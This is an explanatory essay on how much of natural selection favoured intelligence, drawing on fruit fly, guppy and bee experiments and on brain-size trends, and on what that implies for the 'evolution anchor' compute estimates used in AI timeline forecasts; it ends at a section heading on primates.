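# How much of evolution's search was aimed at intelligence?

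## What would it mean for evolution to aim at intelligence, and why does it matter for AI forecasts?

Natural selection makes heritable traits more common over the generations when they help organisms leave more surviving offspring. It has no goals. Larger brains spread for the same reason as thicker shells or better immune systems, and brains shrink where animals with smaller ones leave more offspring. "Aiming at intelligence" is therefore shorthand for how often, how strongly and how directly animals left more descendants because they were cleverer, which biologists can measure, at least in principle.

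The question also matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), because evolution produced human intelligence without a designer. Some forecasters have added up the computation that all nervous systems performed over evolutionary history and used the total as a rough upper limit on the computation needed to build an equally capable machine. Such totals include the nerve activity of every worm and insect, regardless of which traits selection favored at the time. If little of that selection favored intelligence, engineers who select only for intelligence might need far less computation.

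### Fitness, selection and the speed of change

Fitness is the expected contribution of an organism or genotype to the next generation, and field biologists usually measure it by counting surviving offspring. The actual contribution also depends on luck. The resulting random change in gene frequencies, called genetic drift, is strongest in small populations. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives the example of a mutation whose bearers have 1.03 times as many children as everyone else. By a standard approximation in population genetics, such a mutation has about a 6% chance (twice its 3% advantage) of spreading through a large population. Otherwise it dies out, usually while only a handful of animals carry it. A useful gene for better learning can be lost in the same way. *Fruit of Preterition* uses information theory to describe selection in a finite population as a noisy channel,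 with a capacity set by the effective population size.

A trait responds to selection only if parents pass on their differences in it. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a population that comes from additive genetic differences, meaning gene effects that sum and so pass predictably from parent to offspring. The selection gradient is how steeply relative fitness changes with the trait while other measured traits stay fixed. The mean-standardised gradient, which is the proportional change in fitness for a proportional change in the trait, is convenient for comparing brains with beaks or legs. At a value of 1, an animal with 1% more of the trait has about 1% more fitness. Hansen, Pélabon and Houle (2011) point out in *Heritability is not Evolvability* that selection on fitness itself has a gradient of 1. This makes 1 a natural benchmark, though a breeder who keeps only the best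 few animals can exceed it.

For a single trait, they write the response to selection as

R/m = (V/m²) × (βm)

where m is the trait's mean, R the change in that mean over one generation, V the additive genetic variance and β the selection gradient. The term V/m² is the trait's evolvability and βm is the mean-standardised gradient, so the equation reads: proportional change per generation = evolvability × mean-standardised gradient.

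Suppose a population has a mean brain volume of 1,000 cubic centimetres. Hansen and colleagues found a median evolvability of 0.94% for size traits measured as weights or volumes. That figure covers many kinds of trait and may be wrong for brains, but I use it here as an illustration. With a selection gradient of 0.1, the mean rises by 0.0094 × 0.1, or 0.094%, per generation, which is a little under one cubic centimetre. If evolvability and the gradient stayed constant, brain volume would double in about 740 generations. The doubling would take about 7,400 generations with a gradient of 0.01 and about 74 with a gradient of 1.

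In nature neither number holds steady for long, and Hansen and colleagues warn against naively extrapolating from short-term evolvability. But even weak selection, if it persists, causes change quickly by geological standards. So a lineage whose brain size barely changed over millions of years either lacked usable genetic variation or was under no steady net pressure for a bigger brain.

Heritability is a poor guide to how quickly selection can change a trait. Across 1,465 estimates from 157 studies, Hansen and colleagues found that heritability explains about 1% of the variation in evolvability. Linear body measurements have a median heritability of 0.35 and an evolvability of only 0.09%, while life-history traits such as fertility have a heritability of 0.16 and an evolvability of 0.95%. Heritability is genetic variation divided by total variation, and traits with more genetic variation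 tend to have more total variation too. We can therefore infer little from a cognitive test's high heritability about how quickly selection could raise the score. *On The Importance Of Scale In Evolutionary Quantitative Genetics* (Hansen, Holstad and colleagues, 2024) defends this point against a 2023 textbook by Stevan Arnold that preferred heritability. Evolvability also depends on how size is measured. The same brain has roughly nine times the evolvability by volume that it has by length, and a third of the selection gradient.

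Selection on a trait is direct when the trait itself changes fitness. It is indirect when the trait changes because it shares genes or developmental pathways with another trait that changes fitness. Biologists model both with the G matrix. Hansen and Houle's *Measuring and comparing evolvability and constraint in multivariate characters* describes this matrix as a summary of the additive genetic variances and covariances among traits. With two traits, brain size and body size, the change in brain size is its genetic variance times the selection gradient on brain size, plus its genetic covariance with body size times the selection gradient on body size. The second term can enlarge or shrink brains even in a lineage where no animal ever gained fitness from being cleverer.

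### What stands in for intelligence

AI researchers generally use "intelligence" to mean the ability to do well at many different tasks. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), a doctoral thesis on the theory of ideal agents, defines this precisely as a score across a very wide range of problems, with the most weight on the simplest ones. Nobody has such a score for any wild population, living or extinct, so the evolutionary evidence relies on proxies.

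Problem-solving tests, such as opening a box to reach food, come closest to the everyday meaning of intelligence. But hunger, boldness, persistence and a suitable beak or paw also help an animal open the box. Tests of learning, such as how many trials an animal needs to associate a colour with food, depend less on physical dexterity. However, each measures a narrow ability, and a bird that remembers thousands of food stores may be ordinary at everything else. Both kinds of test need live, cooperative animals.

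Brain size is much easier to measure, because skulls and fossils preserve the volume of the braincase. Absolute brain size increases with body size, partly for reasons that have little to do with thinking, and by this measure whales outrank humans. Relative brain size, which compares the brain with what one would expect for a body of that size, corrects for this, but it also rises when the body shrinks and the brain stays the same. Both measures include tissue that does things other than thinking. As Legg notes, a significant part of the human brain controls functions such as breathing, blood pressure, hunger and sleep, and people who lack a cerebellum, a large structure involved in movement and timing, can still be intellectually able.

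Neuron count is arguably a better indicator of processing capacity than brain volume, since some groups of animals pack neurons far more densely than others. But fossils do not preserve neuron counts, and the cerebellum problem remains because the cerebellum holds most of the neurons in a human brain. Summing neurons across animals also gives odd results. A fruit fly has about 10^5 neurons and a human a little under 10^11, so a million fruit flies count for about as much as one person.

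These errors can lead us to overestimate or underestimate selection for intelligence. Selection for a keener sense of smell can enlarge a brain and be mistaken for selection for intelligence, while better wiring in a brain of constant size leaves no trace in the skull.

### Two estimates of what evolution spent

Forecasters count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second. The two main estimates of evolution's compute are easy to misread side by side because one is a rate in FLOP/s and the other is a total in FLOP.

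In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, the philosophers Shulman and Bostrom (2012) asked how much computing power it would take to rerun evolution. An evolutionary algorithm, a program that varies candidate designs and keeps the better ones, typically spends most of its computation on testing candidates. Testing a candidate for intelligence plausibly means running its brain, so they estimated the number of neurons alive at any time. They assumed that each of the world's roughly 10^19 living insects had 10^5 neurons, like a fruit fly, which gave 10^24 neurons. This was deliberately generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. They then multiplied by ten to include copepods (tiny crustaceans), birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, for a total of 10^25.

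The computing power needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical behaviour of a real nerve cell, takes 1.2 million FLOP/s, and a model that divides the cell into many compartments takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. Models that group neurons together take 100 to 1,000 times less per neuron than the very simple model. To replay a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer must also run the simulation a billion times faster than real time. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that this would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s.

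The upper end follows from these inputs, since 10^25 neurons, times about 10^10 FLOP/s each, times 10^9 for the speed-up, is 10^44. For the lower end, the least demanding model needs 1,000 FLOP/s less three orders of magnitude, or 1 FLOP/s per neuron, and 10^25 × 1 × 10^9 is 10^34. The printed figure is 10^31, a thousand times too low, and none of the stated inputs explains the difference. The correction slightly helps one of their conclusions. They estimated that computers improved tenfold every 6.7 years and concluded that even a century of this would not close the gap from the fastest machine of the day, which ran at 10^16 FLOP/s. A century of such growth adds about fifteen orders of magnitude, which is enough to reach 10^31 but not 10^34.

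Ajeya Cotra made the second estimate in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report forecast when "transformative" AI, with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's, would become affordable to train, using six "biological anchors" to estimate the training computation needed. The research group Epoch AI defines the evolution anchor as the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons. Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* quotes the derivation in full. Nervous systems go back some 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm, performing 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any moment. Together they would have performed 10^25 FLOP/s, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds.

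Nematodes are a reasonable choice despite their small size because there are so many of them. Today's seven billion humans, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s in total, which is close to the figure for nematodes, and for nearly all of evolutionary history there were far fewer humans or none.

Shulman and Bostrom give a rate of computation that must be sustained for a year, so comparing their estimate with Cotra's requires multiplying it by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10^7. Their published range becomes 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, and correcting their arithmetic raises the bottom to 3 × 10^41. Cotra's 10^41 is just below that. The estimates are close partly by luck, because two differences roughly cancel. A well-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's worms have about a thirtieth of the neurons in Shulman and Bostrom's count, but each neuron takes about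 thirty times as much computation as in their least demanding model.

Cotra's report gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%, but it matters as an upper bound, because a sceptic who rejected every other anchor could still accept that repeating evolution's work ought to be enough to produce AGI. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* lists the median for each approach: 10^27 FLOP for the computation in one human lifetime, 10^33 for an anchor based on the genome, 10^32 to 10^37 for those based on neural networks, and 10^41 for evolution. In their 2023 review, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt considered the report less informative than it had been two years earlier, because forecasters could extrapolate from actual AI progress instead. The report's forecasts are now dated, but 10^41 FLOP is still the usual estimate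 of how much computation evolution used.

Several critics think Shulman and Bostrom's estimate, which counts only neurons, is too low. Sempere objects that neurons fire in response to a world, so anyone rerunning evolution would have to compute the world as well. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* goes further, arguing that neurons deserve no special treatment. Brain activity makes a brain more capable during a lifetime, but it matters to natural selection only through its effect on survival and reproduction, just as a heartbeat does. The post therefore proposes counting every atom involved. It gives a total of 10^70 operations, although its stated inputs multiply to 10^60, the figure that Ahuja and Schmidt attribute to it. The objection describes selection correctly, but it concerns the computation needed to imitate nature faithfully. Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons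 to estimate only the computation needed for the test that an engineer could not avoid running.

### The claim that most of this was not for intelligence

Human brains contribute little to either total. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 humans. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that these humans had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them, less than a ten-millionth of the 10^25 in their total. Insects account for about a tenth of that total, and the rest is a rough allowance for copepods, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals. For the other total, Cotra treats the typical ancestor as a worm throughout.

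Legg made the underlying argument in 2008, before either estimate appeared. He wrote that no foreseeable computer could simulate evolution on the scale of a planet, but that evolving an artificial intelligence is a much smaller problem. About three billion of the roughly four billion years since the first simple cells passed before multicellular life, and a programmer can skip that stretch by giving the agent a virtual body. In addition, natural evolution optimises the spread of genes, and intelligence is "a secondary feature that is more useful in some ecological niches than others". Legg expected that evolution explicitly aimed at intelligence would progress far faster.

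Legg added the condition that someone must first define and measure intelligence well enough to use it as the fitness function, the score that determines which candidates survive. Even a very large search can be fairly easy if the score is reliable and smooth, but a deceptive score can make a seemingly simple problem practically unsolvable. Legg offered his own measure of intelligence as a foundation and said it was unknown how well it would work.

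Shulman and Bostrom, who credit Legg, adopted both parts of the argument but treated them differently. They held that only a small portion of evolutionary optimisation on Earth has been selection for intelligence. Much of the rest may have gone into molecular machinery, such as the chemistry cells use to obtain energy, which engineers with an electricity supply don't need to reinvent. They allowed for this by starting the count with nervous systems. This excludes a vast number of organisms, since the world holds 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar single-celled organisms, compared with 10^19 insects. The estimate of 10^25 neurons, like Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, therefore already leaves out the evolution of the cell, and lowering either figure to account for the billions of years before animals would subtract the same thing twice.

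The other half of the argument applies to the period that the estimates do cover. Animals with nervous systems faced selection for many things besides intelligence, including an endless contest between immune systems and parasites. Even where cleverness brought rewards, its costs in energy and slower maturation could outweigh them, and in a very deadly environment few animals live long enough for learning to pay. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding these and other inefficiencies could save many orders of magnitude, and said that they had no good basis for estimating how many. (Most of their paper concerns a separate difficulty: observers always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was.)

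Later writers have often conflated this argument with a separate one about how efficiently a process learns. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's report, calls the evolution anchor very conservative because machine learning can progress much faster than the trial and error of natural selection. That would be true even if every animal had been under selection for intelligence alone. Cotra's report mentions both kinds of advantage, observing that the fitness signal in nature was often very noisy and that artificial environments could test much more cleanly for the desired behaviour. Ahuja and Schmidt's table of published criticisms includes figures for several that would raise the estimate, but none for the inefficiency of evolutionary algorithms, which would lower it.

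The response equation gives a first estimate of the effect of weak selection alone. If selection on brains had run at a gradient of 0.1 throughout, and an engineer raised it to 1 with the same evolvability and the same number of animals per generation, the same growth would take a tenth of the generations. That would reduce the count only from 10^41 to 10^40. A much larger reduction requires that selection on cognition was absent or reversed for most of the animals and most of the time in the count, or that most of those animals contributed nothing to the search that ended in human brains.

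## Why does fitness often fail to reward a cleverer animal?

A cleverer animal leaves more descendants only if its cleverness helps its survival and reproduction more than it harms them. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* lists three possible reasons why most animals learn only moderately well. Selection may not favour better learning, the population may lack the genetic variation to improve, or better learning may impair other traits enough to outweigh its benefits. A breeder can test whether the genetic variation is missing by breeding from the best learners and checking whether their descendants learn better.

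### Fruit flies had potential they were not using

Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* reviews a series of such experiments on fruit flies. In the main one, he and Frederic Mery offered each generation two places to lay eggs, one flavoured with orange and the other with pineapple, and added bitter quinine to one of them. Three hours later they offered the same flavours without the quinine. Flies cannot smell quinine, so only those that remembered which flavour had been bitter had a reason to keep avoiding it. Kawecki and Mery bred the next generation from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. They alternated the bitter flavour between generations, so an inborn taste for either flavour gave no lasting advantage.

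Neither the founding flies nor the unselected control populations showed detectable learning in this test. Within two dozen generations, every selected population learned robustly. The controls could reach similar scores with more training, but they forgot most of what they had learned within an hour, while the selected flies still remembered after three hours. The selected flies also did better on a different task, in which they had to associate an airborne odour with violent shaking. However, an attempt to breed flies directly for performance on a shaking task failed, so flies do not improve this readily at every task.

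The flies therefore had usable genetic variation for better learning that natural selection had left unused. Part of the reason is that the better learners' larvae competed less well for scarce food. Mery and Kawecki put eggs from each population into vials with a white-eyed competitor strain and too little food for all of them. Control flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, while the better learners made up about 55% in theirs. Crosses between the replicate populations ruled out inbreeding as the cause.

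The better learners also had shorter lives, by 15% in females and 10% in males. Kawecki thinks this matters less, since wild flies rarely live long enough to age.

Both trade-offs also work in reverse. Flies bred to develop on very poor food became worse at learning as adults. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolss and colleagues, 2008) reports that flies bred for long life learned almost 40% worse when young, though the difference disappeared with age. A population adapting to hunger can therefore lose learning ability through indirect selection, even if learning itself never harmed the flies.

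Better learning does not always have drawbacks this large. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitoid wasps bred to learn quickly, which lived as long as the control wasps and laid as many eggs. The only sign of a drawback was that their learning ability gradually declined after the breeders stopped selecting for it. But even a small drawback can keep better learning from evolving if a slight improvement brings almost no benefit.

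### Paying for a larger brain

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy. The human brain is about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, and in infants the share can reach 50%. An animal with a larger brain has to eat more or use less energy for something else.

Humans have a brain three times the size of a chimpanzee's but use about the same amount of energy per kilogram of body weight. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed an explanation, the expensive-tissue hypothesis, in which a richer diet allowed human ancestors to have a smaller gut that used less energy.

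The best experimental support comes from guppies, which Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and their colleagues bred for larger or smaller brains relative to body size. They started with three sets of 75 pairs. Because a guppy's brain can only be weighed after death, they let each pair breed before dissecting it, then kept the offspring of the pairs with the largest and smallest brains for their body size. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* reports that after two generations, the relative brain sizes of the two lines differed by 7.7% in males and 9.0% in females. After three, the gap was 7.8% and 10.3%, and in a sample of fourth-generation males it was 13.8%. By the fifth generation it had reached 15.4%, with an 11.9% difference in the number of neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*. If the lines moved apart symmetrically,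 each changed by about 1.5% per generation, roughly sixteen times the rate the response equation gave earlier for a selection gradient of 0.1.

The large-brained lines had smaller guts, by 8% in females and 20% in males. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, then tested whether the fish made up for this by eating more or digesting better, and found no significant difference in either. The test could have missed a moderate difference, since large-brained females ate an average of 47 pellets per feeding and small-brained females ate 37, with wide margins of error.

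Tests in other animals have had mixed results. Studies of frog species and of cichlid fish found that larger brains went with smaller guts, but a comparison of 100 mammal species, 23 of them primates, cast doubt on the trade-off. Aiello said in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was wary of extending the guppy result to other species and wanted to see similar work on mammals such as mice.

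Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, came close to that experiment with mice bred for a high or low resting metabolic rate. The high-metabolism mice had larger guts but not larger brains, yet they learned faster which bottle held sugar water and which held quinine. The connections between their neurons also strengthened more after stimulation, a process that underlies memory. These mice appear to have got the energy for better learning by eating more. This evidence is weaker than the guppy evidence in one respect, because neither line of mice was replicated.

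*Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* (Bezerra, Helle and colleagues, 2024) used scans of 70 women to test whether greater investment in the brain reduced investment in muscle and organs such as the liver and kidneys. The researchers could not measure the gut reliably. The estimated effect was −0.41, in the predicted direction, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.13 to 0.23, so the data are also compatible with no trade-off.

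A trade-off between brain and gut therefore looks doubtful as a rule for mammals. A broader version, the expensive-brain hypothesis, fits the evidence better. *Elevational Variation in Organ Size and Brain–Viscera Energetic Trade-Offs* explains that, under this hypothesis, an animal can fuel its brain by taking in more energy or by cutting back on any energy-intensive tissue or activity, including reproduction.

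### Growing up slowly and breeding less

Large-brained female guppies grew more slowly during their first ten weeks, although males did not, and the females had caught up in size by two years of age. The delay can still matter because survival and maturation in guppies depend strongly on body size, and a fish that stays small for longer faces danger for longer before it can breed. Human children also grow slowly compared with other primates during the most demanding phase of brain development. The size of the infant's head may also make childbirth more dangerous.

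A larger brain can reduce fitness most directly by reducing the number of offspring. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) reports that guppies selected for large brains produced fewer young after only two generations of selection. The pattern is less consistent across species. *The impact of environmental factors on the evolution of brain size* (Michaud, Toussaint and Gilissen, 2022), a study of 174 species of land carnivores, found that larger brains went with smaller litters in the weasel family, but litter size was not in the best models for cats, dogs or carnivores as a whole.

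Kotrschal's group tested whether the large-brained guppies were cleverer by training females to find food beside a card with either two or four symbols. The large-brained females did better. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe objected that these fish might be hungrier because their brains used more energy, and so get more practice. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that all the fish had fed every day and that the lines did not differ in their readiness to eat. In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) also found that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. But when researchers repeatedly switched which option was rewarded, brain size did not predict the learning strategies of 96 seventh-generation females. A larger brain seems to help guppies with only some tasks, while its drawbacks are constant.

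### Time and mistakes

Learning has disadvantages beyond the need for brain tissue. An animal that has to learn which berries are poisonous may eat some of them. *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence* notes that gathering information takes time, can expose an animal to predators and may produce unreliable results. Guppies, for instance, approach predators to inspect them. Large-brained females spent less time doing this, perhaps because they learned what they needed sooner.

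Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, distinguish the fitness an animal loses by being able to learn from the fitness it loses by using that ability. The second loss, the operating cost, is how much worse an animal does when forced to learn than an animal of the same genotype that does not have to. Storing memories may account for part of this loss, since other fly experiments have linked forming long-term memories to a shorter life.

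Researchers can weigh these costs against the returns in bumblebees, because they can test a bee's learning indoors and then measure what it brings home. In *The correlation of learning speed and natural foraging success in bumble-bees* (2008), Nigel Raine and Lars Chittka measured how quickly bees from different colonies learned that yellow artificial flowers held a reward and blue ones did not, despite their inborn preference for blue. Colonies differed almost fivefold in learning speed, and the slowest-learning colonies collected 40% less nectar in the field than the fastest. Kawecki cites this as one of the rare demonstrations of a benefit of learning under natural conditions.

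That study compared colonies, however, and a colony of fast learners may also be healthier or better fed. In 2017 Lisa Evans, Karen Smith and Raine followed 85 individual workers through their whole foraging lives and found the opposite. Fast and slow learners collected food at similar rates and made similar numbers of trips per day, but the fast learners foraged for fewer days and so brought home less food in total. The second study is better evidence on whether learning quickly helps a bee to forage, because it measured learning and foraging in the same animals. Workers rarely reproduce, though, so in both studies learning speed would have to affect fitness through the colony.

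### When learning pays

A learner's advantage depends on how the world changes. In 1991 the biologist David Stephens distinguished predictability between generations from predictability within a lifetime. A simple model shows why both matter.

Suppose an animal chooses repeatedly between two foods, only one of which is good at any time. Let q be the probability that the food favoured by an inborn preference is the good one. Let r be the probability that the food an animal found to be good when young is still good when it chooses later. Over N choices, each worth v if the animal gets it right, learning pays if

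N × v × (r − q) > C

where C is everything that learning costs.

In a very stable world, the same food is good in nearly every generation. If an inborn preference picks the good food with probability q = 0.98, even a perfect learner can gain only 0.02 per choice. In a very erratic world, what an animal learns is out of date before it can use it, so a learner's probability of picking the good food, r, might be 0.52 when q is 0.50. The gain is again 0.02. Between these extremes, the good food may differ from one generation to the next but stay the same for most of an animal's life. If q is 0.5 and r is 0.9, the gain is 0.4 per choice, twenty times as much.

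Mery and Kawecki's egg-laying experiment was close to ideal for learning, because the correct flavour alternated between generations and never changed within one. In another experiment, they made the same flavour correct in every generation, and the flies evolved an inborn preference for it. When that flavour was orange, flies that had a chance to learn evolved a weaker inborn preference than flies that did not, probably because learning hid some of the genetic differences between them. When it was pineapple, flies that had a chance to learn evolved a stronger inborn preference.

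The number of choices, N, depends on how long the animal lives. A useful ability can leave a short-lived animal worse off, because most of the losses come early and most of the gains come late. Suppose an animal gathers 10 units of food a day by fixed behaviour. A learner of the same species uses 30 units to build extra brain tissue. It gathers only 8 units a day for its first 10 days, while it tries bad options, and 11 a day after that. By day 10 it is 50 units behind. It then catches up by one unit a day and breaks even on day 60.

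If both animals die on day 40, the learner has netted 380 units and the other animal 400, a loss of 5% for the learner. If both live for 200 days, the learner nets 2,140 and the other 2,000, a gain of 7%. The learner breaks even on day 60. Random deaths barely change this: with the same risk of death every day, the break-even average lifespan is about 58 days. Upkeep matters more. If the extra tissue also burns half a unit a day from birth, the break-even point moves to day 120, and the gain over 200 days shrinks to 2%.

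The same reasoning explains why selection can stop improving a plainly useful ability. Early improvements in learning may help a great deal and later ones less, while each also reduces fitness in other ways. At some point, the gain from the next small improvement equals the loss, and the selection gradient is zero. Animals that learn better or worse than this leave fewer offspring, so a population can stay at this point for as long as its circumstances stay the same, even though every animal relies on learning.

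### When larger brains protect their owners

The strongest evidence that fitness does reward a cleverer animal concerns survival. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, a larger brain lets an animal work out responses to new problems, so it survives changes that would kill a less flexible one. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) summarise the comparative support in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*. Bird species with larger brains survive better in the wild and are better at colonising cities. When people introduce mammals, birds or reptiles to new places, the larger-brained species are more likely to establish themselves, although this does not hold for fish.

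Species differ in many ways besides their brains, so the group tested the idea with its own guppies. They built six artificial streams, stocked each with 800 fish from the large-brained and small-brained lines, and added a pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies. After 13 weeks, 50.2% of the large-brained females were alive, compared with 43.6% of the small-brained ones. Brain size made no detectable difference to the survival of males (38.3% of the large-brained and 40.0% of the small-brained). The researchers suspect that large-brained males lost any benefit because they are also more colourful and easier to see.

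Selection on females was strong. Those with brains roughly 9% to 14% larger had 15% higher survival, which is a mean-standardised gradient between about 1.1 and 1.7. This gradient overstates the benefit of larger brains to the population as a whole, because males gained nothing and it leaves out the smaller number of young that large-brained guppies had. We also can't be sure that better thinking saved the females, since large-brained guppies explore more and have a weaker hormonal response to stress. *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* reports a later experiment that makes a cognitive explanation more plausible. Groups of guppies bred for a larger telencephalon, the front part of the brain, decided faster when a predator threatened.

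The result reversed in safe tanks. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large brains, short life*, kept 60 guppies alone, with plenty of food and no predators, until they died. The small-brained fish lived an average of 1,274 days and the large-brained ones 1,044, about 18% less. The two experiments are compatible because about half the fish in the streams died within 13 weeks of the predator's arrival, so few would have lived long enough for faster ageing to matter. Kotrschal and colleagues propose that larger brains should go with longer lives where cleverness helps animals avoid death, and with shorter lives elsewhere.

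A high death rate can therefore select for or against larger brains. If animals die of things that no behaviour could prevent, such as a hard frost or most infections, a larger brain has less time to make up for the resources it uses. If they die in ways that a quicker or more careful animal could avoid, those deaths select for larger brains.

An animal also has to feed its brain through the worst season. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* describes two groups of rodents, *Peromyscus* and *Otomys*, that have smaller brains at high altitude, where supplying the brain with oxygen and fuel may be harder. Michaud and colleagues found that carnivore species with larger brains had larger home ranges, which may demand more memory and planning, but smaller geographic ranges. They suggest that the brain's energy needs hinder a species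 in colonising new environments, which is hard to reconcile with the buffer hypothesis. Home range and geographic range together explained only 12% of the variation in relative brain size. A benefit seen across species also need not appear within one. Colby, Kimock and Higham (2021), in *Endocranial volume is variable and heritable, but not related to fitness*, found no detectable link between braincase volume and either offspring or lifespan in free-ranging macaques.

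The benefits of a larger brain are thus most likely to outweigh its drawbacks in animals that can expect a fairly long life, have a reliable food supply and face dangers they can learn to avoid. Few of the animals in the evolutionary compute estimates fit that description, since most were worms, insects and tiny crustaceans that lived briefly and usually died young. Learning can still help a short-lived animal, because its value depends on how often the animal can reuse a lesson, and a fruit fly can use one within hours. Most animals that psychologists have tested can learn something. But selection can maintain an ability without improving it, and only selection for improvement would have moved those animals towards greater intelligence.

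## How many lineages evolved larger brains?

Shulman and Bostrom's count showed that most of the world's neurons belong to animals whose brains have stayed small. Even among insects with larger brains, an ant has only about 250,000 neurons and a honeybee just under a million.

A more detailed 2018 count, Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?*, gives a lower total of 10^23 to 10^24. Small land arthropods (mostly springtails and mites), nematodes and fish each account for roughly a third. Wild mammals and birds together have at most about 6 × 10^20, well under 1%. These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Nobody has counted the neurons in a springtail, for example, so the blog uses an estimate of 5,800 based on body size. But the mammal figure would have to be far too low for mammals to make up a large part of the total.

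Some lineages have even lost nervous tissue. Mussels have no head, though they descend from molluscs that had one. Myxozoans, microscopic parasites related to jellyfish, have lost all their nerve cells. An animal that filters food from the water or lives inside a fish has few decisions to make, so it needs less nervous tissue.

### Trends that need no selection for larger brains

The largest brains have nevertheless become much larger. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote on the website Edge that the mass of the largest nervous systems doubled about every 15 million years, from a fraction of a microgram to several kilograms. The maximum size can increase this much even without any steady selection for bigger brains.

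Suppose 1,024 lineages all start with the smallest workable brain. At each step, a lineage has an even chance of doubling its brain size or halving it, except that a lineage at the minimum stays there instead of shrinking. After ten steps, the average brain is about 14 times its original size, and one or two lineages have brains 500 to 1,000 times their original size. About a quarter of the lineages are still at the minimum. The average and the maximum rose because brains could grow but could not shrink below the minimum.

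Biologists call this a passive trend. In a driven trend, most lineages change in the same direction. *Evolutionary Trends*, an introduction to the subject, describes two ways to tell them apart. One is to look at the smallest members of the group. In a passive trend some lineages remain near the minimum, while in a driven trend the minimum rises. The other is to compare ancestors with their descendants, choosing ancestors well above the minimum so that their descendants could have grown or shrunk. If the descendants shrank about as often as they grew, the trend was passive.

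The minimum number of neurons in animals has hardly changed. Nematodes with about 300 neurons are still among the most numerous animals on Earth, and sponges have no neurons at all. The minimum absolute brain size in mammals has hardly changed either. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, the first mammals were small-brained and resembled shrews. Today the Etruscan pygmy shrew's brain weighs less than 0.1 grams, while a sperm whale's can weigh 9.2 kilograms.

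A trend that is passive overall can still contain driven trends. Selection might steadily enlarge brains in one branch and shrink them in another, and the combined record would look like undirected spread. Biologists therefore have to examine the branches separately to find out how often selection favoured larger brains.

### Which mammals show a trend?

Any estimate of relative brain size depends on the brain size expected for a given body mass. Biologists have usually plotted brain mass against body mass on logarithmic scales and drawn a straight line through the points. This assumes that a 10% heavier body goes with the same percentage increase in brain mass in shrews as in whales. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) tested that assumption on 1,504 mammal species and found that the relationship is curved. For the same percentage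 increase in body mass, brain mass increases about 44% less among the largest mammals than among the smallest. One curve for all mammals fitted better than a separate straight line for each order.

*Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) extends the result to 4,679 species, including insects, fish, reptiles and birds. The straight line and the curve can predict very different brain sizes. For a sperm whale, the line predicts a brain of about 12 kilograms and the curve about 7. The actual figure in the paper's data is 7.8 kilograms, which is unusually small compared with the line's prediction but slightly large compared with the curve's.

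Using the curve, Venditti and colleagues estimated how fast relative brain size had changed on each branch of the mammal family tree. On the branch leading to humans, the rate was 23 times the background rate for mammals. On the branch leading to the two elephant species in the study, it was 16 times the background rate over 40 million years. In bats as a group, relative brain size changed about 2.5 times more slowly than the background rate, perhaps because flight limits how heavy a head can be.

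A fast rate of change could mean that brains grew or shrank. To find the direction, the researchers added up the change along the whole path from the first mammals in the tree to each living species. Species with more total change would have larger brains, on average, if most of the changes had been increases, but not if increases and decreases had balanced out.

Across all mammals, species with more change in their past had larger brains for their size. But the pattern came entirely from primates, carnivores and rodents. The trend was about twice as steep in primates as in rodents, and nearly as steep in carnivores as in primates. No trend appeared in whales and dolphins, even-toed hoofed mammals, bats, the group that includes shrews and moles, two groups of marsupials, or a combined group of elephants, sloths and their relatives. So the Marsh–Lartet rule, the old idea that mammals in general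 evolved ever larger brains, is wrong. But primates, carnivores and rodents make up a little over half of the species in the groups large enough to compare.

### The trend in primates

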